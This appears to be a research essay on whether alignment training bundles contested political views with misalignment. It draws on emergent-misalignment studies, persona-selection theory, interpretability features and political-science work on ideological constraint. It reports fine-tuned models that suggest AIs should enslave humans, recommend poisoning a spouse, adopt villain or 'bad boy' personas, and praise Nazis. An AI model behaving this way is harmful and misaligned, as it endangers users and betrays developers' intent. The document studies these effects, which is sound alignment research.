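# Whether alignment training teaches AI models to treat contested political views as signs of misalignment

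## What would it mean for a political view to be bundled with misalignment?

A contested political view is bundled with misalignment when a model has learned to link it with harmful conduct, so that training the model toward one makes the other more likely. The view could belong to the left, the right or neither. Misalignment is behaviour that goes against what developers and users intend, such as deceiving, sabotaging or encouraging harm. Before releasing a large language model, a company uses alignment training to discourage such behaviour and encourage helpful and honest answers. This training also affects how the model talks about politics, and bundling is a possible side effect. Few experiments have tested for bundling directly. Much of the case for taking it seriously rests on the better-studied fact that a small amount of narrow training can change a model's behaviour far outside the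 subject of that training.

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, built a dataset of 200 questions with answers in dry academic prose and trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on it. A developer who wanted a model to answer economics questions from a free-market point of view might use a dataset like this. One question asks what determines the best tax base for raising revenue. The answer favours taxing consumption, on the grounds that taxes on capital income and corporate profits do particularly large damage to efficiency. The dataset names no party or politician, and it passed OpenAI's moderation screening.

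The developer would now like to know whether anything else about the model has changed. A test of school mathematics would be reassuring, since scores stayed within one percentage point. But answers on criminal justice and the environment had moved to the right as well. A version trained on the same content in a chattier tone, when asked about Charles Murray's research, put 70 to 80 per cent of the gap between Black and White IQ scores down to genes. Left-leaning answers to the same 200 questions pushed GPT-4.1 the other way, and that model argued that redistributing power typically takes violence or a credible threat of it. (This is the weaker example, because the prompt had asked for the best case for violent revolution.)

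Whether any of this counts as bundling depends on the exact claim, and explaining that claim requires some background on how a model comes to have a character.

### How a model comes by its character

Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer adjusts a model until it is good at predicting how passages continue in an enormous body of text, including books, news, code and forum threads. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) shows this in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, which took up whichever partisan voice the opening words suggested. After "Medicare for All would", the base model continued "be a disaster for the American people". After "Abortion access in America should be", it continued "a right, not a privilege".

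Fine-tuning, as in the economics case, means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, which usually pairs requests with the answers the developer wants.

Training from feedback uses answers that the model itself has produced. In the original method, people compare answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer trains the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Tam describes several later variants. Direct preference optimisation learns from the comparisons without a reward model, and for mathematics or code a developer can replace the ratings with a check on whether the answer is right. A language model can also supply the judgements. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, as RLHF Book's *Lecture 13* explains, a model criticises and revises its own answers against a written list of principles and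 uses those principles to generate preference data. With any of these methods, if raters mark down both cruel and partisan answers, training discourages both, and a score alone doesn't record which fault an answer had.

One influential account of what the model learns from all this is about personas. A persona is a character that a model can simulate, with its own typical opinions, tone and conduct. Predicting the next line of a speech by Barack Obama, or of a quarrel on a forum, requires some representation of the person speaking. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, proposed that pretraining teaches a model many characters and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant that users talk to. The formal statement in *The persona selection model* treats each training example as evidence about who the Assistant is. Characters likely to respond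 to input *x* with output *y* gain weight, and the others lose it. Writing *c* for a character, this amounts to Bayes' rule:

P(*c* | *x*, *y*) ∝ P(*y* | *x*, *c*) × P(*c*)

A character can become the most likely one because it was common to begin with, or because the answer is much more typical of it than of other characters.

If this is right, the effects of safety training should also spread beyond its subject, and they seem to. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) took a 7-billion-parameter model with no safety training and fine-tuned it on good responses to one narrow class of harmful request, either harassment or illegal acts. The model became safer across a general benchmark. The researchers had also revised the responses to fit a particular ethical outlook, and the model learned that too. When trained on consequentialist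 responses, which judge acts by their results, it agreed more with consequentialist statements than with rule-based ones. The study tested moral theories, not party politics, so the idea that a political outlook in safety data would spread in the same way is an inference.

### The insecure-code experiment

The best-known evidence for the persona account is *Emergent Misalignment*, in which Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the training data consisted of 6,000 requests for code, each paired with a response containing a security hole that nothing in the dataset flagged. When the researchers then asked questions unrelated to programming, the model sometimes answered that AIs should enslave humans, and it suggested muffins laced with antifreeze to a user who had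 had enough of her husband. Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on narrow harmful data.

How often it happened depends on the questions. The rate was 20 per cent on a set of eight questions and about 6 per cent on a set of 48, compared with almost never for GPT-4o without the extra training. The lower figure is fairer because, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, the original team fixed the 48 questions in advance but picked the eight afterwards for showing interesting behaviour.

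In his talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans, one of the paper's co-authors, reports that training on secure code produced no misalignment. Training on insecure code produced almost none when the user had asked for it and given a reason, such as a lesson in computer security. Flawed code alone therefore does not cause the misalignment, and what the code implies about someone who would provide it without warning seems to matter. The team also compared the insecure-code model with jailbroken models, which had been trained to accept harmful requests. Unlike them, the insecure-code model still refused most such requests but gave malicious answers to innocent questions.

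Later work has confirmed the effect but found it more limited. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment on four models, using the eight headline questions and scoring alignment from 0 to 100.

| Model | Before | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
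| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Qwen3 lost eleven points when trained on good code, so some of the damage comes from fine-tuning itself. Schreiber and Goldstein compared training on insecure code with training on secure code in 12 open models and found a consistent effect in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters.

Some of the test questions are themselves political. The 44 prompts in OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) include "What are your political beliefs?", and *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports results for a question on gender roles. A model that had only become more traditional about gender could score as more misaligned if the grader was unsympathetic to that view.

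Researchers still disagree about why emergent misalignment happens. Wang and colleagues found support for the persona account inside GPT-4o. They identified a "toxic persona" direction, a pattern in the model's internal activations that tracks this trait. Strengthening it made the ordinary model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* proposes instead that fine-tuning removes OpenAI's controls and exposes the raw text predictor. Evans's results count against the simplest version of this explanation, since base models show emergent misalignment too, despite having no such controls to lose. Misalignment may still come partly from a loss, as OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that some features weaken in misaligned models and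 that reactivating them can restore good behaviour. The cause matters for bundling because, if fine-tuning only removes controls, a model's new political opinions might just be what the base model would have written, with no link between those opinions and harm.

A commenter on *The persona selection model* raised a more basic objection, that the hypothesis would have fitted the opposite result equally well. The commenter argued that most insecure code comes from programmers who are careless rather than malicious, so base rates would predict a careless Assistant, not a malicious one. A co-author replied that the examples do not look careless, because the response inserts a vulnerability for no apparent reason. The commenter disputed this and asked for predictions made in advance. That request is fair, and it is more pressing for political views, because far more people hold free-market views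 than racist ones. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their account is.

### Which positions count as contested

A contested position is a political view on which reasonable and informed citizens disagree. Examples include views on how heavily to tax capital, how many immigrants to admit and whether to restrict abortion. Factual errors, such as the claim that blocked chakras cause type 1 diabetes, are not contested positions, and neither are bigotry or calls for violence. A model that learned to associate racial contempt with harmful conduct would therefore not be biased against any contested position.

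People disagree about which political views count as contested, because their own politics partly shape whom they consider "reasonable" and "informed", and because political questions often mix facts with values. For example, the left-leaning answer on the tax base is that well-designed systems can tax capital gains and wealth without massive avoidance, while the right-leaning answer focuses on how easily capital escapes taxation. Graham and colleagues treat both answers as factually defensible, and both rest on empirical claims that economists dispute.

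Another answer from their study is harder to classify. When asked about transgender people, a model fine-tuned on snobbish opinions about classical music replied that chromosomes specify a male or female pattern and that no surgery or social affirmation can alter it. Graham and colleagues list this among their extreme outputs. Many people hold this view, and many others consider it demeaning. Scoring the answer requires first deciding whether it counts as an ordinary political view or a sign of misalignment. That is a good reason to test for bundling with clearer cases of political disagreement, such as tax rates, and to report the doubtful ones separately.

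### Five claims that need different evidence

Arguments about political bias in AI often run together five claims.

1. *A model leans politically.* The evidence is its answers to political questions, in more than one format. Tam notes that questionnaires which force a model to agree or disagree tend to find a lean to the left, whereas the aligned version of Llama, free to answer at length, gave balanced text on all 84 of Tam's prompts.

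2. *A model represents a stance and a harmful character as similar.* This takes measurements inside the model: a direction for the stance, another for a trait such as malice, and their overlap, set against the overlap for the opposing stance. Tam supplies one ingredient, a direction that separates Republican from Democratic tweets by members of Congress, and finds that it survives alignment training, but does not compare it with a direction for harm. Almost all the prompts landed on the Republican side of that direction while the text stayed neutral, so a position inside the model is a poor guide to conduct.

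3. *Training on the stance raises harmful conduct.* A test would fine-tune one model on the stance and others on the opposing stance and on balanced answers to the same questions, then look for harm where politics does not come up. The answer about race and IQ is suggestive, but race is close to politics. A rise in deception or sabotage would be cleaner evidence.

4. *Training on harm produces the stance.* Here one would fine-tune on insecure code or bad medical advice and ask about taxes and immigration. Admiration for the Nazis, which Evans calls pretty common in the insecure-code model, does not count, because Nazism is not a contested position.

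5. *Graders score the stance as harm.* The grader may be a reward model or a judge model, which is a language model that grades another model's answers in an evaluation. The test is a matched pair: two statements alike in topic, length and tone that differ only in political side. An unbiased grader finds them equally harmful.

A political view is bundled with misalignment if training a model on the view makes it more harmful, or if training it on harmful behavior makes it adopt the view. Evidence for one effect is not evidence for the other. Suppose most malicious characters in the pretraining text share some opinion, but most people with that opinion are harmless. Training a model to be malicious would then also lead it to adopt the opinion, but training it on the opinion would not make it malicious.

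A model can have a political lean without any bundling. For example, it could favour higher taxes, and further training toward or away from that view could leave it no more likely to deceive anyone. Overlap inside the model could plausibly cause bundling, but only if training acts on it. A biased grader used as a reward model may also create bundling, by giving low scores to both a political view and real misconduct. If the biased grader is used as a judge model instead, it may make bundling appear where there is none, because it counts a mere change of opinion as a rise in harm.

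### Why it matters

A model that associates a political view with bad character may present it weakly, so people who rely on the model would get a poorer account of the debate. The consequences could be worse for people who hold the view. The model might respond with suspicion to a request for help with a speech on cutting immigration, or on abolishing private landlords, but draft a speech for the other side. These are predictions from the hypothesis and would need to be tested with matched requests.

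Bundling poses a safety risk that ordinary complaints about bias do not involve. Developers sometimes change a model's politics on purpose, to correct a lean or to suit a client. If the new view is bundled with misconduct, the change also brings some misconduct, which a developer who is checking the politics may not think to check for. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* cites the brief period when Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes identified as "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic comments. That incident cannot establish bundling because it had no control group.

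The developer may not know that the training data has a political slant. Graham and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 on 50 polished answers about hiring, performance reviews and office policy, written in the style of a progressive human-resources consultant. The resulting model endorsed disruption and "direct action" against fascist organisers, which a company would not think to check for in a human-resources tool.

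## Why do political opinions come in packages?

When Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on free-market economics, its answers on criminal justice also moved to the right, even though the efficiency of consumption taxes doesn't determine how long a burglar should spend in prison. Opinions on taxes and crime also go together in some people and some countries, and a model trained on human writing has many chances to learn the link. A model that judges a person by one opinion is reasoning fairly well if the link reflects something deep about character, but it should conclude much less if the link mostly reflects which party took up which cause.

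### Constraint and how to measure it

Political scientists usually start from *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (Converse, 1964), which uses "constraint" to mean how well you can predict a person's other opinions from one of them. For example, an American who opposes expanding Social Security probably also opposes nationalising industry and taxing high incomes steeply.

Suppose a survey asks 100 people about two views and gets these answers:

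| | Holds view B | Does not hold view B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds view A | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Does not hold view A | 10 | 40 | 50 |

Half of these people hold view B, so a guess about a stranger will be right 50 per cent of the time. Once you know that the stranger holds view A, you can guess that they hold view B and be right 80 per cent of the time. The correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, is

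(40 × 40 − 10 × 10) / √(50 × 50 × 50 × 50) = 1,500 / 2,500 = 0.6

A correlation of 0.6 means that one view accounts for 36% of the variation in the other. That correlation is strong by the standards of opinion research, but guessing a person's view on one issue from their view on the other would still be wrong for one person in five.

Converse's essay also defines constraint in a dynamic sense, as the probability that a change in one opinion will require changes in others. A single survey can't measure this. Fine-tuning experiments come closer, because they change a model's stance on one topic and then measure whether its views on other topics change. The equivalent in a language model is ideological generalisation, a shift in political views across many topics after training on a stance in one.

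### Where constraint comes from

Converse considered logic the weakest source of constraint. Nobody can consistently want higher spending, lower taxes and a smaller deficit, but the Americans who most wanted to expand welfare services in the 1950s also tended to be the keenest on tax cuts.

Psychology explains more of why opinions come in packages. A general outlook, such as a belief in the survival of the fittest, can make many specific opinions seem to follow from one another. The combinations can still surprise an outsider. The Shakers, a religious sect, withdrew from the world much as the Amish do, but they prized labour-saving inventions and built a forerunner of the washing machine.

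The strongest source of these packages, on this account, is social. People in similar positions share interests and information, which gives them similar opinions. A small number of people also assemble ideas into a package and pass it on to others, who come to see it as natural and can learn "what goes with what" without learning why. Converse expected a large majority of Americans to know that communists were atheists, but doubted that more than a quarter would even try to explain the connection.

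### How much of it people show

Converse compared how candidates for the US Congress in 1958 and a national sample answered similar questions, to see how far constraint extends beyond politicians. The figures below are averages of a measure of association that, like a correlation, is zero when two answers are unrelated.

| Link between | Candidates | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Two domestic issues | 0.53 | 0.23 |
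| Two foreign issues | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| A domestic and a foreign issue | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| An issue and party preference | 0.39 | 0.11 |

Interviews from 1956 produced similar results. Only about 2.5 per cent of the sample relied on an abstract scale, such as liberal to conservative, when they talked about parties and candidates. Another 9 per cent mentioned such a scale but didn't rely on it much. The largest group, 42 per cent, talked about which groups a party would help or hurt. One man called himself a strong Socialist because Socialists stood up for the working man, but he also felt strongly that private business should run housing and electric power.

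One of the two main objections to this picture is that it is old. *Static stability and evolving constraint* calls the supposed incoherence of the public "overstated and outdated", and reports increasing ideological thinking among both sophisticated and unsophisticated voters across panels from the 1970s, 1990s and 2010s. Researchers had argued about such a rise for decades. Rapoport (1978) describes a dispute over whether an earlier increase was real or came from changes in the survey questions. Coppock and Green (2022) accept that constraint seems stronger than in Converse's day, but argue that ordinary voters' opinions still correlate only weakly across policy areas.

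The other objection is that surveys are noisy. If only half the variation in each answer reflects a settled opinion, a true correlation of 0.6 will show up as 0.3. Vague questions could therefore make people's opinions look less closely related than they are.

*The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"* (Freeder, Lenz and Turney, 2019) tests this using interviews with the same Americans in 1972 and 1976. Respondents placed themselves and the presidential candidates on four economic issues, including taxes on the rich and guaranteed jobs. Among those who correctly placed the candidates relative to each other on all four issues in both interviews, respondents' own economic views correlated at 0.88 across the four years. Among those who never did so, the correlation was 0.36. The researchers averaged each person's four answers, which should have removed much of the noise in both groups,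 so poor questions are unlikely to explain so large a gap. General political knowledge made much less difference. When respondents were divided into fifths by knowledge, the correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.67.

Freeder and colleagues estimate from several panel surveys that only 20 to 40 per cent of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues. For many people, then, an opinion on one issue is a poor predictor of their opinion on another.

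### Temperament or social learning?

The study also supports the idea that people learn their packages from politics, since knowing where the parties stood predicted stable opinions so well, mainly among people who agreed with their own party. It doesn't prove this, because people who care deeply about an issue might learn the parties' positions for that reason. Freeder and colleagues take no side on which comes first.

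Other evidence shows that arbitrary packages can form. *A semantic embedding space based on large language models* (Lee, Aiyappa and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which a few early movers caused opinions to split strongly along party lines, even on beliefs with no real connection to ideology. Hyrum Lewis and Verlan Lewis take the social account furthest in *The Myth of Left and Right*, arguing that left and right are tribes whose positions share no underlying philosophy.

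Many psychologists think that the packages have deeper roots. John Jost and colleagues proposed in 2003 that a need to reduce uncertainty and manage threat draws people both to traditional morals and to the existing economic order. John Duckitt instead proposed two roots. People who see the world as dangerous tend toward traditional and authoritarian views, and people who see it as a ruthless competition tend to favour hierarchy. This leaves room for a person to be conservative about culture and not about economics. (The scales that psychologists use to measure authoritarianism raise problems of their own, which matter when a grader applies them to a model.)

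Related theories start from moral concerns. In Jonathan Haidt's moral foundations theory, conservatives give more weight than liberals to loyalty, authority and sanctity. Enke and colleagues (2020) start from the observation that policy views correlate in strikingly similar ways throughout the Western world, which would be odd if each country's parties had put their packages together at random. They focus on universalism, the extent to which a person's altruism and trust stay the same as social distance grows. In their multinational surveys, differences in universalism helped explain why the left and the right each support some kinds of government spending and oppose others.

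But Western countries also share much of their political history, so a stronger test has to include non-Western countries. *Are Cultural and Economic Conservatism Positively Correlated?* (Malka, Lelkes and Soto, 2017) used 229 national samples from 99 countries. If a single temperament produced the familiar package, people with right-wing views on sexual morality or immigration should usually have right-wing views on redistribution too. This pattern was uncommon. More often the two correlated negatively, so cultural conservatives leaned left on economics.

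Malka and colleagues call this a contrast between protection and freedom. Some people want both traditional norms and a government that protects them from hardship, while others want less of both. The pattern was typical of post-communist countries, less developed and more traditional societies, and people who pay little attention to politics. Even in the United States, earlier research had found the left-right package mainly among people who follow politics closely.

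These results count heavily against a universal left-right temperament, but they don't show that temperament is irrelevant. Malka and Soto (2015) suggest that a need for security draws people naturally to cultural conservatism, while its effect on their economic views depends on competing influences. A person with that need might want a generous welfare state for the protection it gives, or might reject one after hearing for years that conservatives oppose it. Yilmaz and Alper report a compatible finding from 30 societies in *The link between intuitive thinking and social conservatism*. Intuitive thinking was more strongly linked to social conservatism, measured by loyalty, authority and sanctity, in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies than elsewhere. So even the connection between thinking style and cultural views varies with the setting, although it is the best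 evidence for the role of temperament.

### Several packages in one country

An average correlation can also hide packages. Two views might correlate at 0.6 in one half of a population and at −0.6 in the other. If each view is as common in one half as in the other, the correlation across the whole population is zero, even though the views are strongly correlated within each half.

Delia Baldassarri and Amir Goldberg looked for this in American surveys, grouping people by how their opinions fitted together. They found ideologues, who followed the usual left-right pattern, and agnostics, whose opinions had little connection. They also found a group they called alternatives, for whom conservative views on morality went with liberal views on economics, or the other way round. Andrei Boutyline and Stephen Vaisey mapped Americans' attitudes as a network linked by correlations, and found much less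 variety in how different social groups organised their beliefs. The network centred on whether people called themselves liberal or conservative. That fits the social account, because people can adopt a label before working out any of the positions.

Opinions on even a single polarised issue can form more than two packages. Introne (2023), in *Measuring Belief Dynamics on Twitter*, mapped statements about climate change posted over five months in 2020. The users' retweets split them cleanly into believers and sceptics, but their statements formed many stable combinations of belief. The method was exploratory, and the users were hardly typical, since they had each tweeted about climate change at least 100 times in those five months.

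### What language models know about the packages

Language models have learned a good deal about which opinions go together. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?*, Ma and Powell (2025) asked 376 Americans how much they agreed with 64 statements about public life. They then told GPT-4o how much someone agreed with one statement and asked it to predict that person's answer to another, covering every pair of statements and all five levels of agreement. The correlations between statements implied by the model's predictions closely matched those in the human answers, with a correlation of 0.77 between the two sets.

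The figure fell only to 0.72 when Ma and Powell kept just the pairs with little similarity in meaning, so GPT-4o evidently did more than match statements that sounded alike. It seems able to predict links such as the one between wanting action on climate change and thinking that more guns are bad for society, which correlated at 0.58 among the respondents.

Predicting an individual's answers is much harder. When GPT-4o was given three or eight of a person's real answers, it predicted another answer exactly 40 to 45 per cent of the time, against 29 per cent by chance. The task itself limits accuracy, since statistical models trained on the same survey were right only 44 to 50 per cent of the time.

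*What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues, 2025) compares how much it helps to know who someone is with how much it helps to know their other opinions. Nine small open models predicted the most recent stances of 5,775 users of the website Debate.org. The study scored the predictions with macro F1, which gives equal weight to performance on "agree" and "disagree" and is near 50 for guessing.

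| Information given to the model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 50.5 |
| Demographic profile | 56.0 |
| Earlier stances | 56.5 |
| Both | 57.8 |

The best model, Microsoft's Phi-4, reached 63.5 with both the demographic profile and the user's earlier stances. Earlier stances helped most on subjects such as sport and entertainment. In politics they added little to the profile, and Malone and colleagues take this as a sign that political beliefs are closely tied to social identity. However, the profile included the user's declared political ideology. If it already lists someone as a libertarian, that person's views on gun control add less information, so the result is little evidence that political beliefs are tied to age, sex or income.

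Lee and colleagues used data from the same website to train a small language model to map beliefs, placing beliefs close together if the same users held them. The model correctly predicted which side users took in unseen debates 59 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for always choosing the more popular side.

A model could do well on all these tests and still treat every opinion as evidence about every other. *Beyond Demographics* (Chuang, Nirunwiroj et al., 2024) checked for this with a survey of 564 Americans on 64 disputed claims. The claims fell into nine separate clusters, including one about ghosts and the supernatural and another about partisan topics such as gun control. The researchers asked models to play each respondent, given either a demographic profile alone or the profile plus one of the respondent's real beliefs. The table gives the average error on a scale from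 −3 to 3.

| Model | Profile only | Plus a belief from the same cluster | Plus a belief from another cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.70 | 1.34 | 1.67 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.33 | 1.16 | 1.35 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.51 | 1.29 | 1.55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.91 | 1.60 | 2.16 |

A related belief helped every model, while an unrelated one helped almost none. Ideally, an unrelated belief would change nothing, since a person's opinion about ghosts shouldn't affect a guess about their view of gun control. But Llama's error went up, so the unrelated belief must have moved its answers in the wrong direction.

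### Do models exaggerate constraint?

Ma and Powell noticed that GPT-4o's correlations bunched near −1 and 1, while the human ones ran from −0.65 to 0.76. The study's design accounts for some of the apparent exaggeration, because the model gave one best guess for each of the five levels of agreement, without the scatter of real people's answers. Suppose it treated two views as only loosely linked and, as agreement with the first statement rose from 1 to 5, predicted 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4 for the second. Those predictions would still have a correlation of 0.89 with agreement on the first statement.

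Better evidence comes from simulated surveys, in which a model answers questions in the role of each respondent and researchers compare its answers with those of real people. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) gave three recent models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of people in three American surveys. In the models' answers, opinions on unrelated subjects, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, correlated 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly as they did among the real respondents, and party accounted for 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation. When the researchers compared two samples of real people in the same way, the ratios stayed close to 1.

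The noise problem, in which people look less constrained only because they answer carelessly, doesn't explain the results for one of the models, Alibaba's Qwen. Qwen was less consistent than real respondents when asked the same question twice, which should have weakened the correlations between its answers, but they were still too strong. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol produced the largest distortions, though it answered all of a respondent's questions in one go, which may have made its answers more consistent with each other.

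Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, found the same tendency in two Claude models and two Llama models. Politics explained about 1.5 per cent of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to roughly 67 per cent of the variation in the simulated answers. Expressed as correlations, as in the earlier example, these are about 0.12, which is too weak to be much use, and up to about 0.82. The larger models stereotyped at least as much as the smallest.

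So the exaggeration seems real, at least when a model plays an American whose politics are specified. But it is partly a default that more information can change. Telling Qwen that real people hold mixed views lowered the correlations mostly by making its answers more random. Qwen came much closer to the human pattern when Bang and colleagues gave each simulated person lasting departures from the party line, such as being somewhat more conservative than fellow Democrats on climate.

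The cause is less clear. Models may exaggerate because they learn from what people write, and people exaggerate too. Douglas Ahler and Gaurav Sood found that Americans thought 38 per cent of Republicans earned over $250,000 a year, when about 2 per cent did, and that 32 per cent of Democrats were gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender, when 6 per cent were. These errors are about who supports each party, but people who make them may well describe supporters' opinions crudely too.

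Another possible explanation is that people who write about politics are unusual. Converse guessed that only a fraction of 1 per cent of the population comments publicly on politics, and remarked that these people tend to mistake one another's opinions for the public's. Coppock and Green note that members of Congress hold opinions that predictably follow the left or the right. A model trained on speeches, columns and online arguments sees a lot of text from people like these and very little from people like the Socialist who wanted private electricity. This would produce too much constraint even if every writer described their own views accurately. Neither explanation is directly tested here.

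### From a package to a character

None of these correlations shows that a political view goes with bad character. The surveys asked about opinions, and two opinions can go together because a party needed the voters who held each one. Even if a view did correlate with bad conduct, you might learn almost nothing about a particular person from knowing that they hold it. Suppose 50 of 100 writers hold a view, and 5 of the 100 are malicious, 4 of whom hold it. Then 80 per cent of the malicious writers hold the view, but only 8 per cent of the writers who hold it are malicious, compared with 5 per cent of all the writers.

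This is less reassuring given the evidence that models exaggerate how far party predicts people's views. A model that does this for confidence in banks could also overstate the link between a view and malice, though the survey simulations didn't test for that. A model might also connect an opinion with harmful conduct, perhaps because many abusive posts in its training data express it. If that opinion belongs to a tight package, training against the abuse might push the model away from other opinions in the package, including ones the abusive posts never mentioned. Whether this happens depends on how a model infers a character from an opinion, and role-playing a survey respondent is only indirect evidence of that.

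The packages also change with place and time. The American temperance movement now seems a natural ally of the small-town right, but Converse points out that in the 1880s it had important alliances with the urban left, which temperance principles justified just as well. In post-communist countries today, voters who want stricter sexual morality often also want more redistribution. A model that has learned the American package would tend to guess these voters' economic views wrongly, and any suspicion it attached to the package would fall on different people there. A test for bundling that uses only American issues and party labels could miss both problems.

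## How could a model infer a harmful character from a political opinion?

According to the persona account, every answer in the training data is evidence about what kind of character the Assistant is. An opinion about taxes can therefore count as evidence of bad character even if nearly everyone who holds it is harmless. The strength of that evidence depends on which other characters could have given the same answer.

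### An invented example

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on ten right-leaning answers about tax, and the Assistant could be any of three characters. (The numbers here are made up.) The default assistant prefers balance and would give a right-leaning answer with probability 0.1. An honest, well-meaning character with right-leaning views on tax would give one with probability 0.9. A hostile character, who wishes users harm, would give one with probability 0.6. Before fine-tuning, the probability that the Assistant is the hostile character is 0.001.

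If the answers are independent once you know the character, Bayes' rule multiplies each character's starting probability by the chance that it would give all ten:

P(*c* | ten answers) ∝ P(*c*) × P(right-leaning answer | *c*)¹⁰

Let the benign holder start at 0.099, which leaves 0.9 for the default assistant.

| Character | Before | Chance of giving all ten | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
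| Default assistant | 0.9 | 0.0000000001 | 0.00000000009 | about 0% |
| Benign holder | 0.099 | 0.349 | 0.0345 | 99.98% |
| Hostile character | 0.001 | 0.00605 | 0.00000605 | 0.02% |

The probability of the hostile character has fallen below its initial 0.1 per cent. The benign holder of the opinion was more common to begin with and also explains the answers better.

If the benign holder of the view instead has a starting probability of 0.0001, and the difference goes to the default assistant, the hostile character ends at about 15 per cent. The answers and the hostile character are the same as before, but the model now gives almost no starting probability to a benign character who holds the view. The calculation is the same for ten left-leaning answers about tax if the model has few benign left-wing characters available.

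The amount of training matters too, in a way that is easy to miss.

| Number of answers | Hostile, if the benign holder starts at 0.099 | Hostile, if the benign holder starts at 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 53% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 15% |
| 20 | 0.0003% | 0.3% |

A few right-leaning answers are enough to rule out the default assistant, and the hostile character is then the main alternative. Each further right-leaning answer favours the benign holder by a factor of 0.9/0.6, so the hostile character becomes less likely. This happens only because the hostile character is less reliably right-wing. If it also gave right-leaning answers with probability 0.9, further answers would not change the relative odds of the two, and the hostile character's probability would settle at 91 per cent in the second case. A model that exaggerates how well party predicts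 everything else, as models do in simulated surveys, might wrongly assume that the hostile character is as reliably right-wing as the benign holder.

Alignment training could produce the second case only if it made the benign holder rarer by a larger factor than the hostile one. This could happen if raters marked down thousands of polite political answers but the hostile character had few occasions to show itself during training. If raters instead marked down partisan and hostile answers equally hard, and both characters became rarer by the same factor, the benign holder would still outnumber the hostile one by 99 to 1, and the hostile character would still end near 0.02 per cent. So this calculation supports the usual worry, that training discourages partisan views alongside harmful conduct, only if training also reduces the benign holder more than the hostile one, and nobody knows how often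 real training does that.

A model could also misrepresent the benign people who hold a political opinion. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) had language models write posts as real Democratic-leaning and Republican-leaning users. When the prompt included 30 comments, Google's models often wrote something more toxic than any of those comments, though Mistral's did not show this tendency. If a model can represent partisans only as rude, it has less basis for distinguishing benign ones from hostile ones.

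Real training adjusts billions of numbers a little at a time, without a list of characters or an explicit calculation like this one. But some results closely resemble the inference in the example. Marks and colleagues discuss a model that was trained to use archaic names for birds and then gave the number of US states as 38, as it was in the late nineteenth century. Old bird names are neither harmful nor political, so it is hard to explain this result without an inference about who would use them.

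### Harmful characters inside the model

If fine-tuning selects a character that the model already represents, researchers should be able to find traces of that character. Wang and colleagues found their "toxic persona" with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained it on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data and got 2.1 million features. They then ran a set of prompts through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, and kept the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. To see which of these changed behaviour, they strengthened each one in the original model and weakened it in the misaligned ones.

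One of the ten strongest features, the toxic persona feature, is most active in ordinary text on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chats, it is active on jailbreaks that tell the model to play a role. Strengthening it made GPT-4o answer like a comic-book villain. Several of the other features track sarcasm, including long passages of satirical bad advice. This fits the persona account, since a person who tells you never to see a doctor may well be joking. After reinforcement learning had rewarded bad answers, some reasoning models named a character in their written reasoning. One called itself a "bad boy", and others mentioned "AntiGPT".

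The features also affect behaviour differently. Strengthening the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while strengthening one of the sarcasm features did produce factual errors. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured eight kinds of misbehaviour in eight open models fine-tuned on 13 datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways. There may be no single harmful character for a model to associate with a political view. A model could link a view to contempt for other people without linking it to lying, and an overall misalignment score would not show the difference.

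Anthropic's persona vectors offer a simpler way to find a trait. An automated pipeline takes a description of a trait such as "evil" and writes prompts that draw out evil and non-evil responses. The difference in the model's activations between the two sets of responses is the trait's vector. Adding the evil vector to the model's activations makes it talk about unethical acts. The vector also tends to become active before an evil response begins, and how strongly a dataset activates it predicts how training on that dataset will change the model. This works even for some examples that a language model had failed to flag. The method isn't limited to insecure code or bad advice, so researchers could use it to test whether right-leaning economics answers activate the evil vector more than left-leaning answers to the same questions.

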